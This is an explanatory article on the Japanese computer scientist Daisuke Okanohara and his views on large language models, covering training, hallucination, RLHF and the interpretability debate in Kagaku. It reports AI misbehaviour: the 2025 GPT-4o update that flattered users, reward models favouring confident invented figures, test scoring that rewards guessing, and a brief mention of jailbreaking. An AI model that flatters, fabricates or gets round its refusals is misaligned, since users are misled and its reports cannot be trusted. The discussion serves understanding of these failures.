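# Daisuke Okanohara on the risks of large language models, hallucination and alignment

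## Okanohara's work before ChatGPT and how language models are trained

Daisuke Okanohara (born 1982) is a Japanese computer scientist and the president of Preferred Networks (PFN), a Tokyo AI company he co-founded in 2014. Much of his work concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They can then write, answer questions and follow instructions. In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Okanohara published a short book explaining LLMs and their dangers to the Japanese public. PFN trains and sells its own family of LLMs, called PLaMo.

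### From student projects to Preferred Networks

Okanohara studied at the University of Tokyo. In an interview with Gakusei Shinbun, *Daisuke Okanohara, Co-founder and President & CEO, Preferred Networks, Inc*, he recalled being selected three times for Mitou Youth, a Japanese government programme that pays young engineers to develop their own software. His last project in the programme led to the search-engine business of Preferred Infrastructure, which he founded with Toru Nishikawa and others in 2006, while he was a graduate student. He also interned at Google's headquarters for a month or two and brought its way of developing products back to the company. He received his doctorate in information science in 2010.

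In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier programs had. After that, Nishikawa and Okanohara decided to focus entirely on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. They split off the search business and founded PFN in March 2014.

Three sources agree on the dates 2006, 2010 and 2014: Preferred Networks' *経営者略歴* (2025), a sheet of executive biographies; Nishikawa and Okanohara's *Co-Founders' Message*, on the company's website; and the author's note to the 2023 book. All three probably come from Okanohara or the company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

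Okanohara was PFN's chief research officer in March 2024 and its chief technology officer by July 2025. In November 2025 he succeeded Nishikawa as chief executive, and Nishikawa became chairman. The post is "Chief Executive Officer" on PFN's English pages and president (代表取締役社長) in its Japanese press releases. He still held it in September 2026.

### A language model in 2007

Language models were Okanohara's subject long before they could hold a conversation. With Jun'ichi Tsujii, who worked at both Tokyo and Manchester, he published a conference paper on a weakness of the standard model of the day. That was the N-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the few words just before it. With a window of three words (a trigram model), the probability of a whole sentence is a product:

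P(w₁ … wₙ) ≈ Π P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁)

Okanohara and Tsujii (2007), in *A Discriminative Language Model with Pseudo-Negative Samples*, pointed out that this number is a poor guide to whether a sentence is correct. A sentence with no verb can still score well, while long sentences score lower than short ones because each extra word multiplies the number by another fraction. Rare words lower the score further.

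They wanted a program that would sort sentences into correct and incorrect directly. It needed examples of both kinds to learn from, but published text contains only correct ones, so they generated incorrect sentences with a trigram model. The procedure draws a word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sentence, draws another given the new ending, and stops when it draws an end-of-sentence marker. One sentence produced this way ends with "elements of decoration of this peanut-shaped to priorities tasks across both target countries", which is nonsense as a whole even though most short stretches of the sentence read as correct.

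Okanohara and Tsujii then checked that such sentences could serve as wrong answers. A native English speaker judged a sample of real and generated sentences, averaging 25 seconds each, and misclassified only one, which was generated. Two non-native speakers scored 67% and 70%. Two parsers, programs that work out grammatical structure, could not separate the real sentences from the generated ones, because they found a structure for every sentence except one, which was real. A simple trained classifier that looked at three-word sequences scored 51.28%, little better than guessing. Using combinations of features raised that to 73.65%, and the best version, which grouped stretches of words into classes, reached 74.11%.

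"Correct" in the paper means well formed and natural, not true, so the paper is not early work on AI safety. But it does distinguish a probable sentence from a good one, and its word-by-word sampling loop is essentially the one LLMs use to write today. The other student papers that the British text-mining centre NaCTeM lists, from 2006 to 2009, are about making text processing work at scale: recognising names, sorting documents, and matching biology articles to diagrams of cell processes.

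### Columns, books and company statements

Okanohara's most regular writing since his doctorate is *AI最前線* ("The AI front line"), a technical column in the trade magazine Nikkei Robotics, numbered to match the magazine's issues. In April 2023, Okanohara (2023) wrote about the software behind Kachaka, PFN's small transport robot, in *AI最前線(第93回)カチャカ スマートファニチャー空間を実現するエンジン*. A month later, in *AI最前線(第94回)ChatGPT/GPT-4*, Okanohara (2023) discussed why those systems can converse like a person and handle so many tasks. If the column has always run monthly, it began in August 2015, and nearly ninety instalments appeared before 2023.

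At least one of those columns dealt with the models behind ChatGPT before ChatGPT existed. Nikkei Robotics' *AI最前線(第84回)Foundation Model* (July 2022) has a subtitle about whether giant models will become the basis of future AI systems. The library index lists no author, but the series and numbering suggest that Okanohara wrote it. No text by Okanohara from before 2023 on the reliability, bias or safety of LLMs has been found, though the columns from those years may well cover these topics.

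More sources on Okanohara's views are available from 2023 onward, but they are not equally reliable. The fullest is his book *大規模言語モデルは新たな知能か* ("Are large language models a new intelligence?"; Okanohara, 2023), a 132-page work for general readers published by Iwanami. He is its sole author and had room to qualify his claims, so it is the best evidence of what he thought that spring, though it does not show what he thinks now. He has also written technical books on deep learning and on diffusion models, a technique for generating images and other data.

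In March 2024, at a meeting of Japan's language-processing researchers, Okanohara (2024) covered the whole field in bullet-point slides titled *大規模言語モデル開発の展望と今後の課題* ("Prospects and challenges in developing large language models"). The slides are first-hand and have a clear date, but they are terse. A bullet shows that he raised a point, and often which way he leaned, but leaves out any caveats he may have spoken aloud. The slides list his X account as @hillbig, and his university e-mail name on the 2007 paper was also "hillbig", so there is little doubt that the account is his. Posts there can show when he reacted to something, but they are too short to establish a considered position on their own.

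Interviews are a better source for Okanohara's career history than for figures. He told Gakusei Shinbun that computer performance had grown 1.5-fold a year for decades, and would therefore grow "hundreds of millions of times" in ten or twenty years. At that rate, performance would grow about 3,300-fold in twenty years, and would take nearly half a century to grow by a factor of hundreds of millions. The error may be his or may come from editing or translation, but either way the figure is unreliable.

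Company statements need the most care, because Okanohara's name at the top does not mean that every line can be attributed to him. For example, Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026) announces a 10-billion-yen investment by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The unsigned text says that using AI in critical infrastructure requires people to understand and control how it works. In his signed comment further down, Okanohara discusses reliability, real-time response and continuous operation. Only the comment can be attributed to him, and he made it as the president of a company announcing a deal.

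### Predicting the next token

The risks that Okanohara discusses are hard to understand without some idea of how an LLM is trained. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "It was raining, so she opened her umbrella". The model receives everything up to "her" and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. For simplicity, this example uses a vocabulary of three tokens and invented figures, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real model.

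| Next token | Probability before | Probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| eyes | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| mouth | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| umbrella | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The next word in the text is "umbrella", to which the model gave a probability of only 0.20. Training measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, here −ln 0.20 = 1.61. It then raises the score of "umbrella" in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1 (0.80), and lowers the scores of the other two tokens in proportion to their probabilities (0.50 and 0.30). With a step size of one, the new scores give the probabilities in the right-hand column, and the error drops to 0.78. In a real model, no single sentence changes the probabilities this much, because each step is small and averages over a great many tokens. Each step also changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the model's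 parameters, the internal numbers used in all its predictions.

A trigram model could not learn this. It would predict the next word from only "opened her", and "eyes" is a plausible continuation whether or not it is raining. Okanohara and Tsujii had criticized this inability to use information from elsewhere in the sentence. An LLM can use the mention of rain five words earlier, or something several pages earlier.

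Nobody has to write the answers used in training, because they are already in the text. Kurohashi (2024), the director of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, illustrated this in the talk *AIはどうして急に賢くなったのか、これからどうなるのか* ("Why did AI suddenly get clever, and what comes next?") with a Japanese sentence about measures against the falling birth rate. The model has to predict each word in the sentence from the words before it. The trained model works the same way when it answers a user, treating the question as the text so far and adding one token at a time.

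Okanohara reported in 2024 that PFN's first PLaMo model, which has 13 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of Japanese and English, using 480 graphics processors for just under a month. Developers commonly filter training text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a reference model predicts a document. For the single token above, perplexity falls from 5 to about 2.2 in one step. Okanohara told the meeting that the filter works but that nobody quite knows why, and that well-intentioned changes often turn out to hurt the model. Some effects change as the model gets bigger, so results from a small-scale trial may not hold for a larger one.

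### Abilities nobody programmed

*自然言語処理技術の進化* ("The evolution of natural language processing"), a report from IPA, the Japanese government agency behind Mitou Youth, noted that models trained on text to predict the next token could add, subtract, multiply and divide without being explicitly taught. It likened this to a Japanese saying, roughly "getting used to it beats being taught".

The usual explanation is that predicting the next token well requires other skills in some parts of the training text. Completing "17 + 25 =" with "42" takes addition, predicting the English version that follows a Japanese sentence takes translation, and predicting the culprit's name in a detective story takes some record of who was where. Training keeps whatever parameter changes lower the prediction error, and a change that captures a rule lowers it in many places at once. The model can therefore learn these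 skills even though no one specifies them as training goals.

Memorising the answers would also lower the error, and models do memorise some passages, but they don't have room to memorise all their training text. The PLaMo model just described had more than a hundred tokens of training text for every parameter. A model that cannot store every sum in its training text does better with a method of adding, even a rough one, that also applies to sums outside that text.

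This argument explains why acquiring abilities helps a model during training. It doesn't explain which abilities will appear or when, or show whether the model has found the rule a person would use or a shortcut that happens to give the same answers. Developers can forecast the average error quite well because it falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as models grow. Okanohara noted that the law also holds for "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. But developers can't tell from the curve which skills a model will have. One skill that nobody designed is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the user's request without any change to the parameters. In his slides, Okanohara rates it as a more efficient way to learn than the training procedure that produced it, and asks whether pretraining could somehow use it too.

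In the same talk, Okanohara listed as an open problem how to give LLMs a "psychological model", by which he seems to have meant a grasp of what other people think and feel. He thought the gap between models and humans in this area was large and a serious obstacle to using language well. In March 2024, he doubted that scaling up the existing kind of training would close it.

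## The 2023 book on hallucination, bias and misuse

Iwanami published Okanohara's book *大規模言語モデルは新たな知能か* nine months before the March 2024 talk, as number 319 in its science library, priced at 1,540 yen. Okanohara listed it with his other Iwanami book of that year, which was for specialists, in his slides for an August 2023 talk to game developers, *AIはゲームをどのように変えるのか* ("How will AI change games?") (Okanohara, 2023).

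### The book and its first readers

The prologue begins with the shock of ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The National Diet Library's catalogue record (2023) lists one heading on LLMs' potential to change daily life and society, and another on their potential to threaten society. According to Audible's blurb for the 2023 audiobook, the book covers how LLMs work, what they make possible and whether they might explain how people acquire language. It also considers the good and bad sides of a new intelligence, and how to live with it.

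Eishi Yokota (2023) reviewed the book alongside three others on generative AI in *横田英史の書籍紹介コーナー*, his review column in a trade association's bulletin. Yokota, a former editor-in-chief of the magazine Nikkei Computer, valued it for explaining the technology, which he said few books about ChatGPT did, since most dealt with business, tips for users or the law. He attributed its depth to the research Okanohara did on language models as a student. In the same column, he wrote that a business guide to ChatGPT had little technical depth and advised its readers to supplement it with Okanohara's book.

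*AI Has Never Been a Modest Field* (2023), a debate in the science magazine Kagaku, opened with an essay by the linguist Norbert Hornstein. Okanohara and another machine-learning researcher, Ichigaku Takigawa, replied to it. In a commentary, the psycholinguist Naho Orita recommended Okanohara's book as an accessible introduction but questioned one of its conjectures, that people may also come to understand language by learning to predict it. She objected that a child who knows nothing cannot predict anything, so some knowledge has to come first.

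### A warning about experts

Yokota quoted Okanohara's warning that even experts do not properly understand how to use these systems, what their limits are or how dangerous they can be. Yokota also quoted Okanohara as saying that few kinds of research carry as little risk as LLM research, because developers can forecast the return on their investment.

The second statement is about an investor's risk. It relies on the power law, which predicts a model's average error but not what a bigger model will be able to do. A company can therefore confidently pay for a model whose dangers nobody yet knows. Okanohara's August slides make the same contrast, with one slide on performance that improves predictably with scale and the next on abilities that improve abruptly.

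By December he sounded more hopeful about what experts could find out. In the Kagaku debate he wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems were not black boxes, and that researchers were rapidly working out why they had some abilities and lacked others. Hornstein had cited a test by another linguist, Luigi Rizzi. "He" cannot refer to John in "He said that John is a nice guy", but it can in "The people that he talks to say that John is a nice guy". ChatGPT ruled out John in both sentences, a mistake that Rizzi thought no four-year-old would make. Okanohara replied that researchers could not tell from the answers alone whether the model handled pronouns correctly, and that they should examine its internal processing. Correct answers call for the same caution because, as he noted in the same comment, models sometimes memorise small patterns and apply them.

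### What hallucination is

Yuma Tsuta (2024), in *大規模言語モデルにおけるハルシネーションとその対策* ("Hallucination in large language models and countermeasures"), defined hallucination as generated text that disagrees with real-world facts or with the user's input. Tsuta, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, gave two examples. In the first, a model is asked who first landed on the Moon and names Charles Lindbergh. In the second, it is asked what the enzyme amylase does in saliva and answers that amylase breaks down starch and makes it easier to digest in the stomach. The second error is harder to spot because only the part about the stomach is wrong.

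Tsuta distinguished errors of factuality from errors of faithfulness. A summary is unfaithful if it adds a fact missing from the original document, even a true one. If it accurately repeats a mistake in the document, the error is one of factuality.

Neither Yokota nor Orita described how the book treats hallucination, so the August talk is better evidence of what Okanohara thought about it that year. In the talk, he explained that a developer can give a game character memories by writing them into the prompt, perhaps in compressed form, or by training them into the model's parameters. Under the same heading, he added that hallucination is always a problem.

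He did not give a cause there, but he described the model as combining a short-term memory, which holds its processing of the current text, with a long-term memory stored in its parameters during training. On another slide, he illustrated what prediction requires of a model with his own example, the gap in "So I went with my father to ___ to ask for advice". He concluded that predicting well is largely the same as understanding.

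They do not coincide completely. In the same example, a bank and a lawyer's office might both fit the gap, although the father and child went to only one of them. Even if nothing in the prompt or the parameters determines which one, the model can still produce a fluent sentence. This is an inference from Okanohara's account of prediction and memory, not his own explanation.

Okanohara had emphasised that a model learns meaning as a by-product of predicting words. Jun'ichiro Niimi drew a bleaker conclusion from a similar premise in *大規模言語モデルの構造的問題としてのハルシネーションの不可避性についての一考察* ("On the inevitability of hallucination as a structural problem of large language models"). Niimi argued that hallucination is unavoidable because a model gains knowledge only as a by-product of learning patterns among tokens, and cannot separate the knowledge from the patterns.

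A result that Takigawa cited in the Kagaku debate gives Niimi's premise some support. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but 33% of reversed questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" A person who knew the relationship could normally answer both questions. The model seems to have learned many of these facts in the direction people usually write them.

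### Many speakers and a lossy copy

Takigawa returned to hallucination in a published conversation with Orita, *大規模言語モデルは人間の言語能力の解明に役立つのか？* ("Can large language models help explain human language ability?"; Takigawa and Orita, 2024). He compared an LLM to a word game in which a different person adds each word after reading the text so far. The grammar would come out naturally, but nobody would be responsible for the whole, so contradictions and inventions would be unsurprising. Takigawa thought that an individual speaker has a certain inertia that keeps what they say consistent, but that statistics removes the individual.

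The comparison explains a model's inconsistency better than its gaps in knowledge. It also overstates how independent the speakers are, since every token comes from the same parameters and depends on the text before it. That dependence can entrench a mistake. For example, once a model has written that the first person on the Moon was "Charles", "Lindbergh" is a likely next word.

In his other comparison, which is about ignorance, Takigawa described an LLM as a compressed copy of its training text and likened hallucinations to the artefacts in a JPEG image, where the software has discarded detail and filled in an approximation. An LLM has too few parameters to store all its training text, so it loses detail, and it is more likely to lose a fact that appears once in that text than one that appears ten thousand times.

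But a JPEG viewer has to put some colour in every pixel, whereas a language model can write "I don't know". The comparison doesn't explain why models so often fail to do that.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offered a two-part explanation, first about pretraining and then about tests. For pretraining, they compared writing a correct answer with the seemingly easier job of labelling a given answer as valid or wrong. A model that can write answers can also label them, by calling an answer valid if it gives that answer a high enough probability. If labelling is hard, the model must therefore make errors in writing too. They proved that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in labelling, minus some correction terms. Okanohara and Tsujii's 2007 classifier had a related task, but in the 2025 paper a valid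 answer also has to be true.

Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues derived a lower limit on the error rate from the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Biologists reason similarly when they survey a forest. If they see many species only once, they have probably missed many others.

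This is a more precise version of Takigawa's point about lost detail, and it does not depend on the model being small. It also allows a remedy that Niimi's argument seems to rule out, since a model can learn to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be far less useful than an LLM, but it shows that the errors come from answering without knowledge.

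The second part of their explanation is that most tests discourage abstaining. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points for guessing and 0 for answering "I don't know". Guessing has the higher expected score even if the chance of being right is only 1%. Developers who choose between models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

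If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). Guessing is better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 30% guess | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 75% |
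| 9 | −6.00 | 90% |

So the penalty for a wrong answer has to be more than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points, to deter a guess with a 30% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues wanted test-makers to state the penalty in the instructions, so that a model could adjust how readily it answers, and to change the leading tests instead of adding separate ones for hallucination.

OpenAI published an example alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but if each error loses a point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

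A penalty works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A model with 95% confidence in a false answer will give it even under the harshest rule in the table. That rule also makes a model withhold an answer in which it has 80% confidence, although many users would want it.

### Search, tools and checking

Okanohara's August talk included two techniques relevant to hallucination, though he did not present either as a cure. The first was to put information in the prompt. He listed using the text at hand to override what the model learned in training among the abilities that appear with scale. The second was to have the model use tools. A model can learn to use a tool from a few examples, then use it for tasks that it does badly itself. In 2024, Takigawa similarly recommended calling a search engine or another program where statistics were not enough, and mentioned research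 on adding a fact-checker after the model.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to combine search with a prompt. The system searches documents for passages related to the user's question, puts them in the prompt and asks the model to answer from them. In Okanohara's terms, this moves the facts from long-term to short-term memory. A developer can then update the facts by changing the documents, without retraining the model.

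The model may still stray from the documents. Shiraki, Nishida and colleagues at Toshiba (2026) built a checker to detect this, described in *一階述語論理を用いたRAGにおけるハルシネーション判定手法の検討* ("A method for judging hallucination in RAG using first-order logic"). It splits the documents and the answer into sentences with one meaning each, groups them by meaning and relationship, and uses formal logic to test whether the documents support the answer. Compared with an earlier method, it improved recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the checker catches, by 64.5%. This doesn't mean that models hallucinate less often. A checker can also raise its recall by flagging more answers, including good ones, so the figure alone doesn't show how useful it would be in practice. The checker tests only whether an answer is faithful to the documents, so an answer that repeats an error in the company's document will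 pass.

In *ハルシネーションと記号接地問題* ("Hallucination and the symbol grounding problem"), Daisuke Fujikawa (2025), an education researcher at Chiba University, reviewed the state of generative AI in December 2024 and concluded that the hallucinations reported earlier were basically solved for text. He still found wrong answers to mathematical questions, which he traced to the handling of Japanese, and garbled characters in generated images.

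However, progress on known failures is weak evidence about new ones. Takigawa had observed in the Kagaku debate that developers can easily fix any grammatical failure once someone gives an example, because they can add it to the training data. The same goes for a famous factual mistake. The SimpleQA results, published months after Fujikawa's paper, and Toshiba's work in 2026 count against the idea that hallucination in text was solved by the end of 2024.

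### Bias, private data and misuse

There is much less evidence for the book's other warnings. The prologue's heading about a threat to society and the warning about experts show that Okanohara took the dangers seriously, but they don't specify which dangers he meant. He touches on some of them indirectly in his other writing from 2023.

In the Kagaku debate, he wrote that what a model learns depends on its design, its learning rule and its data. For concepts, he argued from an earlier study of neural networks that the statistics of the data alone determine which ones a model acquires. He was discussing grammar and word meaning rather than prejudice, but if he was right, a model trained on text that treats a group of people unfairly will tend to learn that treatment too. In 2024 Takigawa made the connection to deployed systems, saying that the basic LLM design favours very little in itself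 and that people introduce most of the bias in a working system when they prepare the data.

Okanohara's remark about memorised patterns matters for privacy because a model that stores passages of its training text may repeat a name or telephone number from them. He did not apply the remark to personal data himself, but Tsuta listed privacy among the main problems of LLMs, along with security, correctness and the enormous amount of computing they need.

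Takigawa's word game also suggests why misuse is hard to prevent. He thought it unsurprising that people could "jailbreak" a model (get it to answer questions it is supposed to refuse). If no single speaker controls the whole reply, none can make sure the model keeps refusing. Okanohara's 2023 talk and comment contain no similar discussion of deliberate misuse or false information.

They also don't contain a warning about relying on a few providers. In the August talk, Okanohara expected AI to move to the centre of society, with general-purpose models supporting daily life and connecting to outside services and infrastructure. Such a society would depend heavily on whoever ran the models, but he presented this as a forecast rather than a warning, on a slide about how AI would change the world.

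## Human feedback, control and larger dangers in Okanohara's 2023 writing

Most of ChatGPT's ability comes from learning to predict the next token, but OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it. Yoshimasa Tsuruoka (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, described this extra training in the talk *言語生成AIの仕組み* ("How language-generating AI works"), given in the month Okanohara's book came out. Developers first collect example dialogues and train the LLM to imitate them. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to make the answers reflect what people prefer.

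Okanohara's Kagaku comment mentions neither step, and neither Yokota's review nor Orita's commentary reports how the book explains them, so there is no good basis for saying what Okanohara expected human feedback to fix in 2023. The omission in Kagaku probably means little, because the debate was about how a machine acquires language, while RLHF mostly changes which of its possible answers a model gives. But RLHF was a main tool for controlling chatbots that year, and its weaknesses affected how much control developers had.

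### From pairs of answers to a reward

Someone at a May 2023 seminar asked whether language models could improve by playing against themselves, as the Go program AlphaGo did. Tohoku University (2023) replied in its published answers that Go is a closed world with a clear winner, while the quality of a text depends on human judgement and is hard to express as a number. The model's own probabilities don't help, since probable wording can still be wrong. Developers have since found automatic rewards for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but most other writing still needs a judge.

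RLHF starts by collecting people's judgements of answers. National Taiwan University's lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* use the question "What is the highest mountain in Taiwan?" with two answers, "Yushan" and "Who can tell me?" The second is a natural continuation for a text predictor, since people who post questions often write such things. A person marks "Yushan" as better. According to the slides, choosing between answers is less work for people than writing the example answers for the earlier step.

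The developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the LLM altered to produce a single number, to predict these choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose both answers name Yushan, but A also gives its height. A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap. A gap of 3 would give 95%. If the person chooses A, the error is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and if they choose B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average error over all the pairs, much as pretraining lowers the average error over tokens.

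In the last step, the LLM writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the LLM to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a user's request, y is an answer from the model being tuned (π), and E stands for the average. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the tuned model shifts towards answers that the old one rarely gave. The developers choose β, which sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

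Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the starting model gives A 20% of the time. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| β | Probability of A after tuning |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

With a large β, the model barely changes, but with a small β, training depends almost entirely on the reward model's scores, which is dangerous if they are wrong. The reward model was trained on answers like those the starting model writes, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Without the penalty, training can push the LLM towards text that scores highly but that nobody would want.

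Sora Yamaguchi and Masato Soga (2026), in *日本語 LLMのローカル強化学習と学習過程の検証* ("Local reinforcement learning of Japanese LLMs and verification of the training process"), tried the procedure on their own equipment at Wakayama University because most commercial developers do not disclose how they train their models. They used a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the last step. The answers improved unevenly by the criteria they had set, and in many cases the output did not change at all. The table suggests one possible reason. At a β of 1, the probability of A doubles but B is still more likely, so a system that always writes its most likely answer would still write B. Yamaguchi and Soga also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, and this may have limited the effect. A newer method, direct preference optimization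 (DPO), learns from the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model.

### Approval and truth

Neither formula contains a term for truth. Suppose a third answer gives Yushan's height as 3,997 metres instead of the correct 3,952. A judge who doesn't look it up will like this answer as much as the correct one, and the reward model will learn to score the two alike. If judges find exact figures persuasive, training will reward the LLM for inventing them.

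RLHF works best where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. In the Kagaku debate, Takigawa made a similar point about users, saying that ChatGPT shows its real value only when an answer takes considerable effort to find but is quick to check. For a long legal argument or an unfamiliar medical question, checking an answer may be as hard as writing one, in which case people's approval measures how convincing the answer looks.

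OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a small user trial, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

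OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. A thumbs-up is also a cruder signal than a careful comparison of two answers. But the episode shows that a model can become more pleasing and less reliable in the same update, and that tests built around approval can miss this. Developers can reduce the problem by paying judges to check facts and telling them to prefer an admission of ignorance to a confident guess, but this can't remove the problem for questions the judges can't settle.

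### Okanohara's case that people can understand these models

Human feedback can change a model's behavior without anyone learning what caused it. Okanohara's comment in Kagaku was about the causes of such behavior, although he wrote it to answer a linguist.

Hornstein had argued that LLMs could not serve as a theory of human language. Apart from the pronoun test, he objected that they can learn grammatical rules that no human language has, and that they need far too much text. He wrote that children hear a few million mostly simple sentences, while ChatGPT's training used 300 billion words. He added that even enthusiasts admitted they did not know what was happening inside the models or what biases the models had.

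Okanohara did not think that ChatGPT, at that stage, explained human language ability, and he agreed that people learn far more efficiently than it does, from images and speech as well as text. He still placed himself on the "empiricist" side, which holds that learning from data explains most of language. He was also familiar with the other side, because some researchers in his university laboratory had built language software based on the theories of grammar that Hornstein works in.

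Okanohara did not accept the argument about impossible rules. He wrote that neural networks can represent any function, so showing that a model *could* learn an unnatural rule is little evidence of what it *will* learn from real language. The same distinction applies to safety. Almost any LLM could in principle produce almost any harmful text, so it is more useful to ask what a particular course of training makes likely.

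Okanohara cited proofs and experiments to support his claim that ChatGPT was not a black box. In one experiment, researchers generated strings of words from an artificial grammar and trained a model only to predict the next word. The model recovered the grammar, even when some of the strings broke its rules slightly, and its internal states corresponded to parts of the grammatical structure. Another study, on older networks, found that they learn mid-level concepts such as "dog" before "Shiba" or "mammal", even when the researchers changed the order and content of the data. Okanohara also noted that the models can handle only a limited amount of nesting of one structure inside another.

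These results support the view that people can find out what a network has learned more strongly than the view that they can control one. The researchers had written the artificial grammar themselves, so they knew what to look for inside the model. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what to look for when testing whether a model is honest, or when predicting what it will do if two instructions conflict.

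Okanohara's broadest claim was that, because the brain processes language by computation, computers would eventually reproduce human-like language processing and the algorithms people use to understand language would all become clear. He did not say when this would happen, or that developers would then be able to control an LLM.

### Takigawa's doubts about prediction and testing

The discussants continued the argument by e-mail, and Kagaku printed the exchange in two parts. Only Takigawa and Orita contribute to the second part, from August 2024. Orita reported that Okanohara thought LLMs would help explain human language ability. She could not agree as a researcher, but said she respected the strength of his belief.

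Takigawa quoted Okanohara's prediction about algorithms and said he was sceptical of it. He compared it to the mathematician David Hilbert's motto, "We must know, we will know". Kurt Gödel's results are usually thought to have defeated Hilbert's programme, but the programme greatly advanced mathematics. Takigawa thought beliefs like Okanohara's advanced their field in the same way.

His main objection was that machine learning is built to predict rather than explain. Observations can contradict a scientific hypothesis, but developers fit a machine-learning model to the observations, so reproducing them does not make it an explanation. He said that treating an LLM as a theory of language is like treating an aeroplane as an explanation of how birds fly.

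Takigawa's example in the first debate was to find the number missing from 2, 4, □, 8. Most people say 6, from the rule 2n. But the formula n³ − 7n² + 16n − 8 also fits the three known numbers, and it gives 4 for the missing one. Choosing between the two rules therefore requires something besides the known numbers, such as a preference for simple formulas, which researchers call an inductive bias.

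A developer who tests an LLM is in the same position. The test can cover only a limited number of cases, while users can type anything. Two models might agree on every test case and still differ on a request nobody tried. Takigawa concluded that it is safer to assume a model has not captured the true rule outside the range of its tests, even where a true rule exists. He called this a central problem of AI safety research. In 2023 he had already said that text from such models was unsuitable for running a bank's core systems or automated surgery.

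Okanohara's approach offers one solution. If researchers could tell from a model's internals whether it had learned 2n or the longer formula, they could predict its answer in the untested case. Takigawa would probably reply that what they find may be too complex to use. GPT-4, he pointed out, is already a formula with an enormous number of terms, and the reason it explains nothing to us may be that human understanding is limited. On that view, people could be unable to predict what a model will do even if Okanohara is right that nothing in it is hidden.

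Developers can limit a model's uses before settling this. They can restrict what it can access, check its output with other software, or require a person's approval for important actions. These measures reduce the harm from failures that nobody predicted, but they also make a general-purpose system less useful. The argument about language itself has also continued. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) took it up in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, published in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, which printed about forty pages of commentaries on the article.

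### Non-human speakers and catastrophic risk

At the end of his Kagaku comment, Okanohara wrote that AI was advancing at an astonishing speed and that its handling of language would very probably improve further over the next ten years. He expected AI to keep processing language differently from people. He saw an advantage in this, because non-human speakers would give people a new way to understand their own language. He also expected researchers to borrow from human development to make AI learn from less data. He conjectured that children learn efficiently because different kinds of learning switch on at set times, each building on the results of the last.

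This is a scientist's hope for a new object of study. It does not address what such a speaker might do, or who should be responsible for it. The book covered a wider subject, including how people should live with a new intelligence, and its tone was less comfortable. Yokota introduced its warning about experts by saying that the models acquire functions their designers did not anticipate. The wording is Yokota's, but it fits Okanohara's account of abilities that emerge with scale. It is also the closest this evidence comes to a concern about control, since designers cannot guard in advance against an ability they don't expect.

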